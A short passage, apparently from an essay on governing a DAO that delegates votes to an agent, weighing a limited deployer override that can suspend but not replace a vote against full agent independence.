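The DAO could reduce these problems by limiting the override so that the deployer can suspend a vote but not replace it. A suspension would extend the ballot by two days, return the votes to the members who had delegated them, and publish the deployer's reasons and stakes immediately. The deployer would still have some influence, because many of those members would not vote. But a suspension would stop the thief's proposal without letting the deployer turn a no on Alder into a yes.

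For most organisations, that is a better trade-off than an agent nobody can stop. Full independence makes more sense when mistakes are easy to reverse, such as when choosing the topic of a monthly meeting, but the deployer seldom has much reason to interfere in those decisions anyway.
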